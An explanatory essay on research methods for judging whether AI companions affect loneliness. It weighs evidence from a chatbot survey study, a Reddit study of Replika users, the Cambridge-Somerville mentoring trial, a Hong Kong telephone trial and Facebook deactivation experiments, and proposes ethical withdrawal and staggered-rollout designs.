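If b is positive, people who used chatbots more in March were lonelier in July than others who had been equally lonely in March. If d is positive, people who were lonelier in March used chatbots more in July than others who had used them equally in March. Both can be positive. Some versions of the model compare each person only with their own average, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as shyness.

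When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

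Such a model can't rule out causes that change during the year. If a woman's closest friend starts to drift away, she may turn to a chatbot within weeks but feel the full loss only months later. Her chatbot use would then predict her loneliness without causing it. The surveys asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, and these did not predict more chatbot use, which makes some such explanations less likely. But people wouldn't report the gradual loss of a friend as a major event.

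Noise in the loneliness question can also create a false link between chatbot use and increasing loneliness. Suppose two women both score 5 out of 7 in March, but one usually scores 6 and was having a good day, while the other usually scores 4 and was having a bad one. The woman who is usually lonelier is more likely to be using a chatbot. If she is, and they score 6 and 4 in July, the chatbot user seems to have become lonelier although nothing has changed. The link appeared with the single question, which is generally noisier than a longer questionnaire.

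In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests instead that chatbots are more likely to affect passing feelings of isolation than people's stable view of their social lives. Both explanations fit the results, and the researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Only 979 people, or 46%, completed all four surveys, and everyone reported their own use and loneliness.

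The study's evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots held on both measures and is stronger than its evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier, which is suggestive at best. But the study didn't find that chatbots reduced loneliness either, and Dunn says nobody yet knows whether they help people who are severely lonely.

### Replika users' posts on Reddit

Researchers can also avoid relying on people's memories by studying what they wrote before and after they started using a companion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The researchers compared 1,984 of them with thousands of people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such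 as Alexa, or about neither.

They first matched people who had posted in similar ways beforehand, including how often they wrote about loneliness and depression. Then they calculated

extra change = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference between the groups. It assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

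Software trained on posts from mental health forums flagged posts that seemed to express loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts flagged for loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share flagged for suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Some other changes were more encouraging, such as a greater focus on other people in users' posts.

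The loneliness result is weaker than it looks. On the paper's own measure of change, lonely language hardly increased among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika may have prevented a similar fall, but regression to the mean could also explain the difference. If Replika users already wrote about loneliness more than most people, the matching would have picked Alexa users who were writing about it unusually often that year. Their lonely language would then have returned to its usual level regardless of Replika's effect on its own users.

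The software may also have wrongly flagged many posts as lonely. It was about 90% accurate in tests, but lonely posts are probably rare. If 2 in every 100 posts were about loneliness and the software classified 90% of both lonely and other posts correctly, it would flag about 12 posts, fewer than two of them correctly. People who join a forum about AI relationships also start writing more about feelings, which could increase the number of flagged posts even if they felt no worse.

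Some people may also have first posted about Replika because something had gone wrong. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023, and Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature that February. A user who had been content for two years and then joined the forum to complain would count as a new user.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. Many described comfort, a place to speak freely and more confidence with people, but also worried about relying on the companion too much. The interviewees weren't the people whose posts the researchers analyzed, so the study can't show whether someone's praise matched what happened to them.

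The researchers go too far in arguing that a randomized trial would be impractical and unethical because people choose companions for personal reasons. Guingrich and Graziano ran such a trial with Replika.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The longest comparison between what people said about a program and what happened to them comes from a mentoring program that began in 1939. Richard Cabot, a Boston physician, wanted to know whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble. His staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, some of whom adults considered difficult and others average. They paired boys who were similar in family, health, behavior and other characteristics, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counselor.

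*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that the counselors visited twice a month on average for five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent many of them to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. The program began with 325 pairs, but wartime shortages reduced it to 253 pairs, or 506 boys, in 1942.

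Follow-up studies in 1948 and 1956 found that the program had no effect on crime. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced 98% of the participants, who were by then in their forties. NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two-thirds of the men who had been in the program felt it had helped them. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's research assistant recalls that some men believed they would have gone to prison without their counselors.

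*Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) compared the two groups on whether the men had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these was true of 42% of the men who had been in the program and 32% of those who hadn't. A simple calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference, which is about 10 points.

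The men couldn't have known this, because none of them could see how he would have turned out without a counselor. Some of the men McCord traced also didn't answer her questions, so approval among everyone in the program may have been lower than two-thirds.

Researchers still disagree about whether the program did harm. According to McCord's son, the treated men did significantly worse on all seven measures he describes, and those who had spent longer in the program did worse still. But these are the seven he thought worth mentioning out of a larger number, and some comparisons will favor one group by chance. Counselors may also have spent longer with the boys who had the most problems.

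The groups may not have been fully comparable either. The staff put brothers in the same group instead of tossing a coin for each, which affected 40 boys. When they shrank the program in 1942, they decided whom to drop based partly on how cooperative the boys were and how much effort the counselors had already spent on them. They also dropped each boy's partner, which kept the groups equal in size but not necessarily alike, because only the boys with counselors had been selected this way. Among those who remained, 38% of the boys in the program and 32% of the others were living without their father. That gap could easily be chance, but it may still explain a little of the difference in how they turned out.

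Welsh and colleagues checked death records 72 years after the program ended and found no statistically significant difference in mortality. They conclude that the earlier harmful effect on mortality didn't persist, but their results don't rule out that it did. The estimated death rate was 18% higher among the men who had been in the program, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The study didn't re-examine crime, alcoholism or mental illness.

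Explanations of how the program could have done harm also differ. McCord thought the counselors had left the boys disillusioned by raising their expectations without giving them the means to meet those expectations. In 1999 she and two colleagues suggested instead that boys at the summer camps had encouraged one another to misbehave. Disillusionment could affect someone who gets used to a companion that is always patient and available, but the summer camp explanation has little to do with talking to a robot at home.

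Even if the program did no harm, which is the most generous reading, it failed to reduce crime, which was its purpose, so the men's approval was misleading about whether it worked. The best defense of their approval is that McCord didn't measure everything of value. A lonely boy who spent five years with an adult who took him swimming and helped him with arithmetic may have been happier then, and his gratitude would be accurate evidence of that.

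This study shows that sincere approval can last for 30 years without any measured benefit, and that researchers who stop after ten years can miss a difference that appears later. It doesn't show that AI companions probably harm people, because its participants were boys with human mentors in the 1940s.

### A year-long trial by telephone

Researchers in Hong Kong ran a year-long randomized trial during the pandemic with older people who lived alone, felt lonely, had money problems and lacked access to digital technology. Their average age was nearly 77. Companies and agencies may object that such trials are too hard to run with frail, isolated people, but *The HEAL-HOA Dual Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can be done.

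The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three programs, each with eight half-hour phone calls over a month. One group learned behavioral activation, which means planning and doing rewarding activities. Another learned mindfulness, and the comparison group had friendly conversations. Trained older volunteers who had been lonely themselves ran all three programs.

Everyone therefore got the same amount of attention from similar people, and attention alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Participants in the comparison group also had less reason to feel disappointed than people left on a waiting list. The researchers measured loneliness before the calls and 1, 3, 6 and 12 months after they ended. A year after just four hours of calls, people who had learned behavioral activation or mindfulness were still less lonely than those who had only had friendly conversation.

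Friendly conversation is also the closest of the three programs to what many AI companions offer. The result suggests that a companion might do more lasting good by helping people plan a walk or a visit than by chatting. But every group got calls, so we can't tell whether friendly conversation helped too. Participants with larger social networks at six months tended to be less lonely at twelve months. Tang and colleagues think the programs worked partly by enlarging those networks, although people who were already becoming less lonely may have found it easier to make friends.

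An agency could copy this design by giving some people a companion and others the same amount of time with a volunteer. It would have to keep calling participants for a year after either arrangement ended, but the calls would cost little compared with buying several hundred robots.

### Taking the product away

Trials usually give a product to people who have never used it, so they show little about people who have used it for years. A withdrawal experiment starts with existing users and randomly assigns some of them to stop. This avoids waiting years for habits to form, and it tests the product on people who chose it.

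In the best-known example, Hunt Allcott and three other economists (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept their accounts. The effect was small, but users' attachment to Facebook would suggest the opposite, since the typical user had wanted about $100 to give it up for a month. Several weeks after the experiment, people who had stopped were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

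This comparison included only people willing to stop using Facebook for about $100 or less, so it largely missed those most attached to it. A study of AI companions would have the same problem, because the users who would find it hardest to stop are the least likely to volunteer, and they are the ones researchers most need to understand.

In the closest AI experiment, regular ChatGPT users became less lonely after two weeks without AI. ChatGPT is mostly a practical tool, so the result may not apply to someone who treats a chatbot as a partner or a robot as a friend. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned established users of a dedicated companion to stop using it. The unpublished ElliQ trial would have come close, because it included a follow-up after people gave up the robot.

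The length of the break can determine the result. The table uses three invented patterns to compare loneliness in people who stop using the companion with loneliness in people who continue. A positive number means those who stopped are lonelier.

| What the companion had been doing | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing loneliness for as long as people used it | +4 | +4 | +4 |
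| Nothing, though people missed it at first | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Crowding out other people | +4 | 0 | −3 |

A one-week study couldn't distinguish among these, and a company could cite the four-point rise as proof that its product works. Even a twelve-week study would miss the benefit if a companion had given people the confidence to make friends and they kept those friends afterwards. Stopping would then make no difference, and the companion would look useless. To detect that benefit, researchers would need to compare its users with people who had never had it.

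Some participants will also replace the companion with a general chatbot, which would hide part of the effect of stopping. Researchers should ask about this and report it as an outcome, because it matters whether people turn to their neighbors or to another app.

### Gentler ways to get a comparison

For some users, losing a companion could be dangerous. People have reported grief and anxiety when companies closed or changed their products. A man who relies on a chatbot during suicidal episodes shouldn't have to give it up for research, and a woman with dementia might agree to a break and then not understand where her robot has gone. The possible benefit to future users doesn't justify exposing these people to serious distress.

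Excluding everyone at risk would leave only participants who hardly need the companion, so researchers also need safer designs. They could reduce use gradually, arrange phone calls from a person during the break and let anyone restart at once without giving a reason. How many people restart, and how soon, would be useful evidence of dependence. Hwang and colleagues recommend that study chatbots monitor for signs of harmful reliance, alert the researchers and help participants stop if the risk becomes too high. This would be sensible in any long trial, including one that gives people a companion without later taking it away.

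Researchers could also encourage people to take a break instead of requiring it. Suppose they randomly offer half of a group of users a free weekly lunch club that meets when they would normally chat. If the offer leads an extra 20% to stop using the companion, and average loneliness falls by 0.5 points more than in the other half, the estimated effect of stopping is a drop of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 points, for those who stopped because of the offer. But this assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to stop using the companion, and a lunch club could also reduce loneliness directly. A simple reminder to take a break is less likely to do that, though fewer people would stop in response.

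A staggered rollout, like the one New York could have run with ElliQ, tests a product without taking it away from anyone. Suppose an agency has 800 eligible people and can install 200 robots every three months. It draws lots to decide who goes first and measures everyone's loneliness each quarter. Just before the last group gets its robots, the first 200 people have had theirs for nine months and the last 200 have had none. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a three-point difference in loneliness from final scores alone, if no more than about one person in eight drops out. The agency must compare people on the same date, because loneliness may rise in winter or fall after a pandemic.

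The main limitation is that the comparison ends once everyone has a robot, so this rollout can't show what happens after two or three years. An agency could extend the comparison by installing the robots more slowly, but that would be hard to defend if people got no help while they waited. It could offer them a telephone program like the one in Hong Kong, which would give them some help and make the comparison a stricter test of the robot.
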